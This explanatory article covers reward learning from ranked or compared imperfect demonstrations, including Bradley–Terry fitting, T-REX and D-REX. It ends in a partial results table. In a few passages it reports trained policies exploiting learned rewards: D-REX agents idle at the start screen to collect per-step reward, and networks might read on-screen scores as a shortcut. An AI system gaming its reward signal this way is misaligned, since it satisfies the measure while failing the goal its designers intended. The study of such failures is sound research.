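# Learning Reward Functions from Ranked and Compared Behaviour of Imperfect Demonstrators, and the Human Effort It Takes

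## Why does learning a goal from demonstrations also learn the demonstrator's mistakes?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers a goal from records of behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, where an engineer writes the goal as a numerical score and a program searches for behaviour that scores well. This is useful because people can often demonstrate a task whose goal they could not write as a formula. However, most methods assume that the demonstrator performs the task well. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the field's algorithms as inferring a reward function that explains an expert's demonstrations. Many people who might want to teach a machine are not experts, so a separate line of work asks people which of several imperfect attempts is better and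 infers the goal from their answers.

### The basic terms

A robot carries coffee from a kitchen to a desk across a floor divided into squares. Its state is the square it is on, and its actions are moves to neighbouring squares. A trajectory is the sequence of squares it visits on one trip, with or without the moves it makes. A policy is a rule that chooses a move in each square or gives each possible move a probability.

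The reward function gives every square a number. Suppose the robot's owner wants the coffee quickly and without spills, so the true reward is −1 for each square the robot enters and a further −10 if that square is on a rug. A trip's return is the sum of these numbers. Researchers often discount later rewards, multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t for some γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a spill ten moves away counts about a third as much as a spill now. The coffee robot example doesn't need discounting. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) uses the standard term "Markov decision process" for the combination of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount factor.

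The owner steers the robot by remote control and is therefore the demonstrator. The owner is not very good at it.

| Trip | Squares entered | Of these, on the rug | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's first trip | 12 | 1 | −22 |
| Owner's second trip | 14 | 0 | −14 |
| Straight across the rug | 6 | 2 | −26 |
| Best possible route | 8 | 0 | −8 |

Both of the owner's trips are suboptimal demonstrations, because they score below what is achievable under the owner's own goal.

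### Copying the actions, or inferring the reward

Behavioural cloning is the most direct way to use the two recordings. It treats each recorded pair of state and action as a training example and fits the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. If the owner steered onto the rug on one of two passes through the same square, the fitted policy will do so about half the time, because nothing in the calculation distinguishes errors from correct moves. Brown and colleagues expect a cloned policy to do about as well as the demonstrator on average. It can do worse, because a small deviation takes the robot to squares where it has no examples to copy, and the errors compound.

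Inverse reinforcement learning looks more promising. It infers a reward function, then uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that earns a high return. If somebody moves the rug, the owner's old moves become useless, but a penalty on rugs still applies. A robot with the right reward function could also find the 8-square route that the owner never drove. Standard methods lose much of this advantage because of how they choose the reward.

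Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm performs close to the expert even if it never recovers the expert's reward function. Such guarantees describe behaviour by features, which are countable properties such as squares entered and rug squares entered. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, two policies with the same average counts earn the same average return, whatever the weights. The owner's two trips average 13 squares and half a rug square, so any policy with those averages earns −13 − 5 = −18, the same as the owner's average. This guarantee is strong when the demonstrator is excellent, but a policy that matches a poor demonstrator's averages performs just as poorly.

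Many different policies can match the same counts, so the method needs a rule for choosing among them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the distribution over trajectories with the highest entropy, which is the one that shows no preference beyond what the matched counts require. When actions have certain outcomes, this gives every trajectory τ the probability

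P(τ) = exp(return of τ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(return) over all possible trajectories. Trips with equal returns are equally likely, and each extra unit of return makes a trip about 2.7 times as likely. To fit the weights, the algorithm repeatedly adjusts them by the difference between the demonstrator's feature counts and the counts that the model predicts. It stops when the difference is zero. At that point the counts match, and Ziebart and colleagues note that the learner then performs equivalently to the demonstrator regardless of the demonstrator's actual reward weights.

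They built the method to predict the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using over 100,000 miles of GPS records. On trips held back from training, the predicted routes shared 78.8 per cent of their distance with the routes the drivers took, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that assumed the fastest route. Reproducing bad habits is useful for predicting what drivers will do, but not for an owner who wants better coffee delivery. The approach still spread well beyond prediction. In 2022, Gleave and Toyer called a later variant, maximum causal entropy, the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning.

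A learner can sometimes do better than the demonstrator. The matching policy scores −18, but a planner could use the fitted weights to look for the single trip with the highest return. If the owner's slips are random and fairly rare, the weights may still come out roughly right, and the planner's trip may beat the owner's. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) grant that maximum-entropy methods tolerate limited and occasional errors in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, which introduced the ranking method T-REX. Habitual errors, however, can be learned as part of the goal. If a blocked camera leads the owner to detour past the window on every trip, and the features include closeness to the window, the fitted reward will favour window squares, and a better planner will visit them more reliably.

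### Why behaviour alone does not settle the goal

More recordings would not necessarily help. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that even a perfectly known optimal policy is compatible with a large set of reward functions. A reward of zero everywhere is always a possible solution, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out. Every trip then has the same return, so even one spent circling on the rug is optimal. Ng and Russell's remedy was to prefer the reward function that separates the observed policy most sharply from its alternatives. This is reasonable when the demonstrator is an expert, but for the coffee robot's owner it favours a reward function that makes the owner's steering look as good as possible.

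Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling all the rewards, for example, does not change the best route. Observers can remove another part by watching an optimal demonstrator in enough different environments. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) identified a further ambiguity that appears when the demonstrator may be irrational. Watching the demonstrator in more environments cannot remove it.

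An agent can be modelled as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and wants to recover R. But for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, such as one that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Observation alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

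The natural reply is that such a planner is a contrivance, and that a sensible observer would prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together, and found that the preference for simplicity does not help. Three explanations of the owner's driving are about as simple as any explanation can be:

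- The owner has no goal (reward zero everywhere) and just drives this way.
- The owner values exactly the moves made, and makes them perfectly.
- The owner is averse to exactly the moves made, and picks the worst move every time.

Reversing both parts of any explanation, the goal and the way the demonstrator pursues it, also makes it barely any longer. An owner who dislikes spills but sometimes blunders onto the rug produces the same driving as an owner who loves spills and is systematically bad at causing them. The two explanations imply opposite behaviour for the robot.

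The one-line theorem is beyond dispute. The results on simplicity assume a programming language in which operations such as negating a reward are short to write, which seems a mild assumption. The explanation people would find reasonable may be more complex than the degenerate ones, but this is a conjecture, and the support for it is qualitative. People from different cultures disagree about what counts as rational, and nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring a person's goals from their behaviour. The reversed explanation is a problem even if the conjecture is false.

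Armstrong and Mindermann did not conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge one another's aims and errors all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. A method for learning from imperfect demonstrators has to include some of these assumptions.

### What a comparison adds

In a comparison, a judge states which of two attempts served the goal better. Suppose the owner watches the recordings and prefers the 14-square trip that stayed off the rug to the 12-square trip that crossed one square of it. If entering any square earns a reward of a, and a rug square adds b, the preference requires 14a > 12a + b, so b must be less than 2a. This rules out the all-zero reward, which would score both trips equally. Brown and colleagues note that any strict ranking of two attempts rules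 it out in the same way.

Now the owner makes a third trip, of 10 squares and clear of the rug, and prefers it to the 14-square trip. This requires 10a > 14a, so a is negative. Only the ratio of the two numbers affects the choice of route, so we can set a = −1, which puts b below −2. The straight line across the rug then scores below −10 and the clean 8-square route scores −8, so the robot takes the clean route. No recorded trip was that good, and the method never had to treat any of them as good. The example favours the method, because somebody supplied two features that happen to be the right ones.

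Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to comparisons, because answering a question is behaviour too, and a judge who reliably named the worse trip would look just like a judge with the opposite goal. But learning from comparisons assumes that the judge's answers mostly follow the goal, which is often easier to believe than standard inverse reinforcement learning's assumption that the demonstrator acts nearly as well as possible. Brown and colleagues mention people who perform a task well themselves but struggle to teleoperate a robot, and people who can't perform it well because of limited precision or a physical impairment. Both groups may still be able to see which attempt went better.

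The learned goal depends on who judges the behaviour. When demonstrators rank their own attempts, their actions and rankings come from the same goal, though a driver who is unaware of a bad habit may also overlook it when judging. When somebody else judges, the method learns the judge's goal, whatever the demonstrator was trying to do. *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (El Asri, Geist and colleagues, 2016) takes advantage of this by letting any policy, good or bad, produce the trajectories, which an outside expert then scores.

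An automatic rule can also supply the answers. Often the rule is a simulated comparer, which computes the answers from a true reward that the experimenter knows. Such an experiment tests the learning algorithm with nearly ideal answers and gives no information about human error. Other rules work without the true reward, for instance by assuming that a policy gets worse as a program adds more random noise to its actions.

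### From hand-picked features to neural networks

The idea of inferring a reward from comparisons is older than the name preference-based learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Evaluation* (Freire da Silva, Costa and Lima, 2006) replaced the expert demonstrator with an evaluator who only had to decide which of two behaviours was better. In experiments with three simulated rescue robots in a building with doors and stairs, a simulated evaluator answered between 3 and 28 queries before the algorithm settled on its reward weights. The figure of 3 is less impressive than it looks because that robot could neither open doors nor climb stairs, so its queries revealed little about either. When the researchers gave the weights learned with that robot to one that could open doors, the second robot scored −0.870 on one of the two objectives, where −0.768 was achievable.

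*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) used no human demonstrations. The robot shows a behaviour, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, an algorithm fits a score to the rankings, and the robot uses the score to search for the next behaviour to show. In a simulated maze, the robot reached its target after showing 39 behaviours on average. It needed 140 when the search relied directly on the expert's preferences, with no learned score to filter out unpromising candidates. The "expert" was a programmed rule that preferred whichever behaviour came closer to the target or reached it sooner, so the count of 39 doesn't reflect human fatigue or uncertainty about the goal. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), presented at the same conference, also aimed to combine preference learning with reinforcement learning.

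A year later, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) explained their motive in *APRIL*. They observed that in swarm robotics, an expert can hardly write a reward function or demonstrate what each robot should do, but can often still rank what the robots did.

In *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control*, Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami (2012) learned a reward function from comparisons of recorded conversations. They argued that standard inverse reinforcement learning treats all training dialogues as equally appropriate and so cannot use annotators' ratings of them. They converted the ratings into pairwise preferences and fitted the reward function to those. Their method outperformed the dialogue-control algorithms they compared it with.

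By 2016 researchers were trying other labels for imperfect attempts. El Asri and colleagues used numerical scores, treated each score as the trajectory's return plus random error, and found the reward weights by least-squares regression. Under their assumptions, the expected squared error of the learned reward is roughly proportional to the number of features divided by the number of scored trajectories. They also argued that scoring each trajectory once is less work for the expert than comparing every pair. Shiarlis and colleagues used only two labels, success and failure. As Brown and colleagues describe it, their method matches the feature counts of the successful demonstrations while avoiding those of the failed ones.

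Wirth and colleagues surveyed preference-based reinforcement learning in 2017. In the same year, Christiano and colleagues trained neural networks on people's comparisons and used the learned rewards to train programs to play Atari video games. People had to give thousands of answers while the programs trained. According to Brown and colleagues, earlier preference-based methods used only reward functions that were weighted sums of hand-crafted features. For the coffee robot, somebody would have to know in advance that rugs matter. A neural network can in principle pick out the rug from camera images, but it can also represent far more reward functions that fit the same few comparisons.

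## How is a reward function fitted to ranked behaviour?

The coffee robot's owner gave two answers, and the two resulting inequalities were enough to find a usable reward. But if one answer is wrong, there may be no reward function that satisfies every inequality. Most methods therefore treat each answer as evidence about the reward rather than as a strict constraint. They assume that a judge usually prefers the trajectory with the higher return, and makes more mistakes when the two returns are close.

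### The Bradley–Terry probability and the loss

Write R(τ) for the return of trajectory τ under some candidate reward function. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that the judge prefers trajectory j to trajectory i as

P(j over i) = exp(R(τⱼ)) / [exp(R(τᵢ)) + exp(R(τⱼ))].

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(R(τⱼ)) turns this into

P(j over i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(τⱼ) − R(τᵢ)])),

which is the logistic function of the difference in return. If the returns are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. A difference of 1 gives 73 per cent, a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent and a difference of 5 gives 99 per cent.

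Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry introduced the model in 1952 to rank items from paired comparisons. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, liken it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. In the original model, each item has its own score. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) still uses it this way, turning comparisons of coding agents' recorded attempts into one score per attempt. Such scores give no information about an attempt that nobody compared. Inverse reinforcement learning instead scores every trajectory by summing rewards from the same reward function, so the fitted function can also assign a return to behaviour that nobody has recorded yet.

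To fit the reward function, a program minimises the cross-entropy loss:

L(θ) = −Σ log P(j over i).

The sum runs over all pairs in which the judge placed j above i, and θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the reward function, such as the weights of a neural network. A pair adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gives the judge's answer a probability of 50 per cent, 0.11 at 90 per cent and 2.30 at 10 per cent. The reward function with the lowest total makes the judge's answers most probable. A blog post, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Preferences*, explains that a tie can be included by counting it as half an answer in each direction. Christiano and colleagues handled ties this way and discarded pairs that the person could not compare. The loss has hardly changed since, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) presents it as the standard framework.

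### Why fitting needs no reinforcement learning

The Bradley–Terry formula resembles the maximum-entropy formula except in its denominator. The maximum-entropy denominator, Z, sums over every possible trajectory, so the program must recompute how the demonstrator would behave each time it adjusts the weights. In a large environment, this means repeatedly solving a planning or reinforcement learning problem. The Bradley–Terry denominator has only two terms, one for each of the recorded trajectories being compared.

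In each fitting step, the program adds up the predicted rewards along two recordings, compares the predicted answer with the judge's answer, and adjusts the weights. As Brown and colleagues point out, this is binary classification, the same kind of problem as sorting photographs into cats and dogs, and it needs no access to the environment. Reinforcement learning is run only once, after the reward function is finished. The reward function can also be fitted to old recordings of a system that nobody can rerun. *TROFI* (2025) fits a reward function in this way to a fixed collection of recorded data, only some of which is ranked.

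A drawback of this loss is that it depends only on each trajectory's total reward, or return. Two reward functions that give every recorded trajectory the same return have the same loss, even if one spreads the reward along the route and the other puts it all on the last square. The comparisons do not determine which states deserve the credit, so that depends on the features or the network, and on how the recorded trajectories happen to overlap.

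### One fit by hand

Suppose a judge has ranked three attempts by a walking robot. The reward function has one weight for metres walked and one for arm swings.

| Attempt | Metres | Arm swings | Score at the start | Score after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (worst) | 1 | 4 | 0 | −0.1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C (best) | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.9 |
| D (not in the data) | 8 | 3 | 0 | 2.1 |

With both weights at zero, every attempt scores zero, so the model gives each of the three answers a probability of 50 per cent. The summed loss is 3 × 0.693 = 2.08.

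Gradient descent changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Each pair's contribution to that direction is the better attempt's feature totals minus the worse one's, multiplied by the probability the model gave to the wrong order. The differences are (1, −1) for B over A, (3, −1) for C over A and (2, 0) for C over B. They add up to (6, −2), and multiplying by the probability, 0.5 for every pair, gives (3, −1). A step of size 0.1 moves the weights from (0, 0) to (0.3, −0.1).

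The model now gives the three answers probabilities of 60, 73 and 65 per cent. Their losses are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.44, a total of about 1.26. Attempt D, which the judge never saw, scores 2.1, higher than every demonstration. Ranking D first is a simple extrapolation. It is correct if walking further is still good beyond four metres, which the data cannot confirm.

The negative weight on arm swings has a weaker basis. Nobody objected to arm swings, but they happened to fall from 4 to 3 as the ranking rose, so the fit gave them a negative weight. Weights of (1, 0.5), which reward arm swings, give scores of 3, 3.5 and 5.5 and reproduce the judge's ranking just as well. More training on the same data would not help. No pair has more arm swings in the better attempt, so each further step lowers the weight or leaves it unchanged, and after a second step the weights are about (0.49, −0.17). A robot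 trained on this reward would hold its arms still even if swinging them helped it to balance. Learned rewards often go wrong because of spurious features like this one. Here, one comparison between two attempts that differed only in arm swings would determine the sign of the weight.

Researchers still use linear fits like this one. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) applies the Bradley–Terry loss to hospital patients' records without anyone comparing them pair by pair. The method pairs every record in a favourable group, which includes stable patients who did not go into shock, with every record in an unfavourable group of patients who did, and fits a linear reward that ranks the favourable records higher. This fit can also pick up coincidences, so an action that clinicians take mainly with the sickest patients could get a low weight even if it helps them.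 *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes the criticism further by giving a one-step decision problem as a counterexample to fitting rewards with this kind of ranking likelihood.

### What a difference in return leaves open

Because the model uses only differences in return, anything that raises both returns equally has no effect on the fit. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) works through the most troublesome case, in which a constant c is added to every reward. This raises the return of an n-step clip by cn. If both clips have n steps, the additions cancel, and the comparisons provide no information about c.

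In the coffee robot example, the owner preferred a whole trip of 10 squares to one of 14, which showed that the reward for entering a square is negative. If the owner had compared clips of five squares each, that reward would have cancelled out of the comparison, and +1 per square would have fit as well as −1. With +1, the robot would maximise its reward by never reaching the desk, instead of getting there quickly as it does with −1.

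The constant is harmless if every episode lasts equally long, since it then adds the same amount to every policy's return. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their experiments, but the reason they gave was that ending an episode when a robot falls over reveals information about the task. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) instead describes treating a finished episode as continuing forever with a reward of zero. Choices between clips that run past the end then show how the reward for acting compares with a fixed zero. Knox and colleagues found that without a correction for this problem, the standard model did catastrophically badly in grid worlds where episodes end, with both simulated and human answers.

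Knox and colleagues also doubt that people judge a clip by its total reward. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash, while another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the second clip's total reward, but the first clip ends before the crash can lower its own, so the model predicts that people will prefer the first. The researchers suspect that most people would choose the second.

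### T-REX step by step

T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation) applies the loss to neural networks. Brown and colleagues tested it on eight Atari games and three simulated robots that had to move forward. The procedure has six steps.

1. **Collect and rank trajectories.** For the robots, Brown and colleagues trained a program on the true reward, saved it at intervals and recorded 1,000 steps from each saved version. They kept only the poorer recordings, between 9 and 40 of them depending on the test. For each game they recorded 12 full episodes. In the main experiments the true score supplied the ranking. T-REX uses only the observations and does not need to know which actions the demonstrator took.

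2. **Cut them up.** Twelve ranked trajectories yield just 66 pairs, too few to train a neural network well. The program therefore picks two trajectories at random and takes a random sub-trajectory of the same length from each. The piece from the higher-ranked trajectory counts as the better one. The robot experiments used 5,000 such pairs, 50 steps long. Most of the Atari experiments used 6,000 pairs of between 50 and 100 observations.

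3. **For Atari, respect the order of time.** The piece from the better trajectory may not start earlier than the piece from the worse one.

4. **Fit the reward.** A network gives each observation a number, the program sums the numbers over each piece, and the two sums go into the Bradley–Terry loss. For the robots, Brown and colleagues trained five networks separately, each on different random pairs, to guard against overfitting. A state that one network overrates by accident is less likely to mislead all five.

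5. **Normalise the output.** The five robot networks can have different scales, so the program divides each one's output by its standard deviation before averaging. For Atari it passes the output through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

6. **Run reinforcement learning.** A standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, searches for a policy that earns a high learned reward. On the Atari games this took 50 million frames. The robots also received a fixed penalty for using large joint forces. That penalty alone did not make them move forward, so the learned reward was doing necessary work.

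The person's part ends after the ranking, and the resulting policies often beat the best demonstration.

### Why inherited labels are noisy and still useful

A poor trajectory can contain good stretches. The owner's first coffee trip entered 12 squares, one of them on the rug, and ranks below the clean trip of 14. Cutting the first trip into overlapping pieces of three squares gives ten pieces, at most three of which touch the rug. The other seven or more are as good as anything in the clean trip but are still labelled "worse". With two badly driven trips, some labels would be backwards, because a clean piece of the worse trip could be compared with a rug crossing from the better one.

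The fitted reward can still penalise the rug. If the features are squares entered and rug squares entered, two pieces without rug squares have the same feature values, so comparing them doesn't change the weights. The pairs with a rug square all lower the rug's weight. With more trajectories, some pairs will be labelled backward and raise it, but they should be in the minority as long as rug squares are more common in the lower-ranked trips. If the input is camera images, training will also push a neural network to fit the mislabelled pairs using differences in lighting or furniture. The effects of these accidental differences partly cancel over many pairs, provided that the differences aren't correlated with the ranking.

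Cutting trajectories into pieces creates more training examples but no more judgements. The program can draw thousands of pairs from 12 trajectories, but all of them come from one ranking of 12 items. If the lamp was on during all the poor trips, every extra piece repeats the same misleading association.

Cutting trajectories into pieces can also destroy information. The owner preferred the clean 10-square trip to the clean 14-square trip because it was shorter, but any three squares from one earn the same reward as any three from the other. A piece reflects its trajectory's reward per step, not the total. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) explicitly makes a related assumption, that reward is spread evenly along a trajectory. Its method fits numerical scores and gives each piece a share of the trajectory's score in proportion to the piece's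 length.

Under the time-ordering rule for Atari, the piece from the better episode never starts earlier than the piece from the worse one. In many games the later stages earn more, so a late piece of a poor episode may be better than an early piece of a good one, and the rule excludes such pairs. Brown and colleagues found that it worked better than random pairing, and suggest as a second reason that it favours rewards which rise as the game progresses. The rule also adds an assumption that the ranking does not contain, because a network can lower its loss by rewarding any sign that time has passed. That assumption is reasonable in Breakout, where bricks disappear as the player succeeds, but would be a poor one for a robot that has to return to the kitchen after each delivery.

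### Choices left to the user

The length of the pieces matters a great deal. On the racing game Enduro, training on short pieces produced a policy that scored no points, so Brown and colleagues switched to 2,000 pairs of nearly complete episodes, dropping up to five frames from the start and keeping only every third to sixth frame. For long tasks with several stages, *SPLASH!* (2025) compares whole trajectories because short pieces may come from different subtasks, and ranking those against each other makes little sense. Whole trajectories have more reliable labels, but there are fewer distinct pairs of them, and each pair gives less information about which moments mattered.

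When people judge clips directly, the clips no longer inherit their labels, but choosing a clip length still involves a trade-off. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. They used clips of one to two seconds.

A network trained on Atari screens could learn to read the displayed score, or merely to count its digits, without learning anything about play. Brown and colleagues covered the score and the number of lives in every game, along with other indicators such as the count of remaining enemies in Beam Rider and the lower half of the dashboard in Enduro. Christiano and colleagues also blacked out the score. Hiding these inputs keeps an experiment fair, because the aim is to infer the goal from behaviour. In an application, somebody has to know beforehand which inputs offer a shortcut, and hiding them can remove relevant information.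 For example, Brown and colleagues covered the oxygen meter in Seaquest, although Christiano and colleagues told their human judges that letting the submarine run out of air was very bad.

**Regularisation** keeps a flexible network from fitting chance patterns in the data. It is needed even in the walking robot example. The judge's three answers are perfectly consistent, so doubling the weights to (0.6, −0.2) lowers the loss from 1.26 to 0.76, and doubling them again lowers it further. The loss has no minimum, and the weights would grow as long as training continued. A penalty on large weights stops this. Christiano and colleagues set aside about 37 per cent of the comparisons for each network and tuned the penalty until the loss on the set-aside comparisons was 1.1 to 1.5 times the training loss.

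They also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time. Every predicted probability then lies between 5 and 95 per cent, so no single answer can add more than about 3.0 to the loss. Without this assumption, one careless answer about two clips whose returns differ by 10 would add 10 to the loss, and fitting it might distort the whole reward function.

For D-REX, a later method that creates its own rankings by adding noise to a cloned policy, Brown and colleagues used early stopping on the Atari games. They held out a fifth of the 40,000 pairs and stopped training when the error on these pairs failed to improve six times in a row. This is a useful check on overfitting to particular pairs, but a weak one on extrapolation, because the held-out pairs come from the same pool of trajectories as the training pairs.

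### The arbitrary scale of the reward

Rescaling all the rewards leaves the best policy the same, but it affects how well a reinforcement learning algorithm runs, since the algorithm's settings suit rewards of a certain size. Christiano and colleagues call the scale arbitrary and set the standard deviation of the reward to 1 for their robots and 0.05 for Atari. The scale also matters when the learned reward is added to another reward term. In T-REX's robot experiments, the ranking contains no information about how much forward movement should offset one unit of the penalty on joint forces, and dividing the learned reward by its standard deviation sets that trade-off.

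In theory, a judge's errors can reveal the scale of the reward function. If a judge picks one trajectory over another 73 per cent of the time, the Bradley–Terry model puts the difference in their total reward at 1. If the judge picks it every time, we learn only that its reward is higher. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every transition that can occur, provided the judge's errors follow this model exactly and the judge can compare trajectory fragments of any length. Error-free comparisons never determine the scale, and sometimes leave other features of the reward function undetermined too.

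Error-free comparisons can leave out information needed to make decisions. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning some amount w. The gamble is worth taking only if w exceeds 10. An error-free judge of outcomes ranks winning above safety and safety above losing whatever w is, so the answers do not show which action is right. T-REX is close to this case because a ranking orders each pair of trajectories only once. The relative sizes of its rewards therefore depend heavily on the network, the cutting procedure and the regularisation. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result for noisy comparisons depends on unlimited data and on the precise form of the noise, and real judges are unlikely to match that form.

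Researchers who use a simulated comparer have to choose the reward's scale themselves, which determines how decisive the model's preferences are. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) rescales the true reward until the mean preference probability is 0.9. Researchers can also avoid the scale problem by not scoring trajectories separately. *Robometer* (2026), a reward model for robots, takes in two videos at once and predicts which better fits the instruction. Its rank correlation on unfamiliar data was 0.655, compared with 0.325 for a Bradley–Terry version. The paper's explanation is that separate scores are sensitive to differences in calibration between batches of training data. But comparing two videos does not give a reward for a single state, and Robometer is also trained on progress and success.

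The sigmoid that T-REX applies to each state's reward for Atari can reverse the order of two trajectories. Suppose one trajectory has two states with raw rewards of 6 and −3, and another has two states with raw rewards of 1 each. Their raw returns are 3 and 2, but after the sigmoid they are about 1.04 and 1.46. The fitting step uses the raw sums, while reinforcement learning optimises the sums after the sigmoid.

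The sigmoid also makes every reward positive, which brings back the problem with the constant, that a policy always gets more reward by staying alive longer. Brown and colleagues tested how much this mattered for D-REX, which uses the same sigmoid, by training a policy only on a reward of +1 per step. On Beam Rider that policy scored about 5,584, against 7,220 for D-REX, so survival alone could account for much of the D-REX result. On Enduro it scored 0 against 248, and on Seaquest 1 against 801, because in both games a player can keep the episode going indefinitely by doing nothing. Policies trained with D-REX sometimes behaved similarly, waiting at the start screen and collecting small rewards. To discourage this, Brown and colleagues added four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranked them below everything else.

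## When does the learned behaviour surpass the demonstrator?

A fitted reward helps the coffee robot's owner only if the policy trained on it drives the robot better than the owner does. The 2019 T-REX paper reported high scores but had no theory to explain them. Later that year, in the paper that introduced D-REX, Brown and colleagues proved a sufficient condition for the learned policy to outperform the demonstrator.

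### How bad the demonstrator has to be

Let ε be the true reward minus the learned reward in each state, and ‖ε‖ the largest size of this error in any state. The learned policy has a higher expected return than the average demonstration if

demonstrator's shortfall > policy-optimisation error + 2‖ε‖ / (1 − γ).

The shortfall is the gap between the best achievable return and the demonstrations' average return, both measured with the true reward. The policy-optimisation error is how far the trained policy is from the best one, and γ is the discount factor.

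If γ = 0.99 and the learned reward is off by at most 0.01 in any state, the error changes a policy's return by at most 1, because the discount weights 1, 0.99, 0.99², ... add up to 100. If reinforcement learning finds the best policy for the learned reward, that policy scores at least as high on the learned reward as the truly best policy does. Under the true reward, the learned policy's return may be up to 1 lower and the truly best policy's up to 1 higher, so the learned policy is at most 2 behind. It therefore beats any demonstrator whose average return is more than 2 below the best. That gap is small if rewards lie between 0 and 1, since returns then lie between 0 and 100. With a reward error of up to 0.1, the demonstrator would have to be more than 20 below the best for the same guarantee to hold.

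This calculation assumes that reinforcement learning works perfectly on the learned reward, so it needs no separate term for policy-optimisation error. In the published condition, that term can be above zero even under this assumption, because Brown and colleagues define it as the largest difference between the discounted feature counts of the trained policy and those of the truly best policy. These counts can differ if the learned reward is slightly wrong, or if the trained policy takes an equally good route through different squares. The proof also assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The features can be hand-picked or taken from the internal outputs of a neural network.

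The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it assumes the worst about where the errors fall. Suppose the coffee robot's learned reward is right everywhere except in a cupboard, where it is too low by 0.5. The robot had no reason to enter the cupboard, so its route doesn't change, yet the shortfall the condition requires rises from 0 to 100. An overestimate could do harm, because reinforcement learning would lead the robot to the cupboard if the learned reward there were high enough.

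The condition is also easier to meet when the demonstrator is poor. Someone who performs almost perfectly has almost no shortfall, so even a small reward error removes the guarantee. This comparison assumes the same reward error for both, but a worse demonstrator may well make it larger. ‖ε‖ covers every state, including those no recording reached, and a player who always dies early leaves no recordings of the later levels. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) makes the related criticism that T-REX and D-REX fix the reward before reinforcement learning begins, and the new policy can then enter states that the demonstrations never contained.

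Even when the condition holds, it ensures only that the learned behaviour beats the average demonstration, not the best one. A coffee robot that scored −15 would beat the owner's average of −18 but do worse than the owner's second trip, which scored −14. Users also cannot check the condition without knowing the true reward, so it is more useful for explaining results than for predicting them.

### T-REX with correct rankings

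The main T-REX experiments took their demonstrations from partly trained programs and their rankings from true scores, so no two full episodes were in the wrong order. With 12 demonstrations per Atari game, Brown and colleagues obtained these scores in 2019:

| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 686 | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 221 |
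| Enduro | 39.8 | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 627 | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 373 | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 333 | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. A form of behavioural cloning that works from observations alone scored below the average demonstration in every game. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's. GAIL beat the average demonstration only in Space Invaders, even though Brown and colleagues gave it better data, ten episodes from the version of the program that had produced the best demonstration.

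Each T-REX score is the average over 30 episodes of the best of three training runs, and picking out that run requires access to the true score. This selection hardly matters in Breakout, Enduro and Q*bert, because the three-run average would exceed the best demonstration even if the other two runs had scored nothing. In Beam Rider, Seaquest and Space Invaders, the best run's score is not high enough to guarantee this, so the published scores are not enough to tell how reliably T-REX beats the best demonstration.

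Brown and colleagues sorted the recordings by quality and built increasingly good sets of demonstrations, which they called stages. The table gives the distance each simulated robot travelled, averaged over five training runs.

| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
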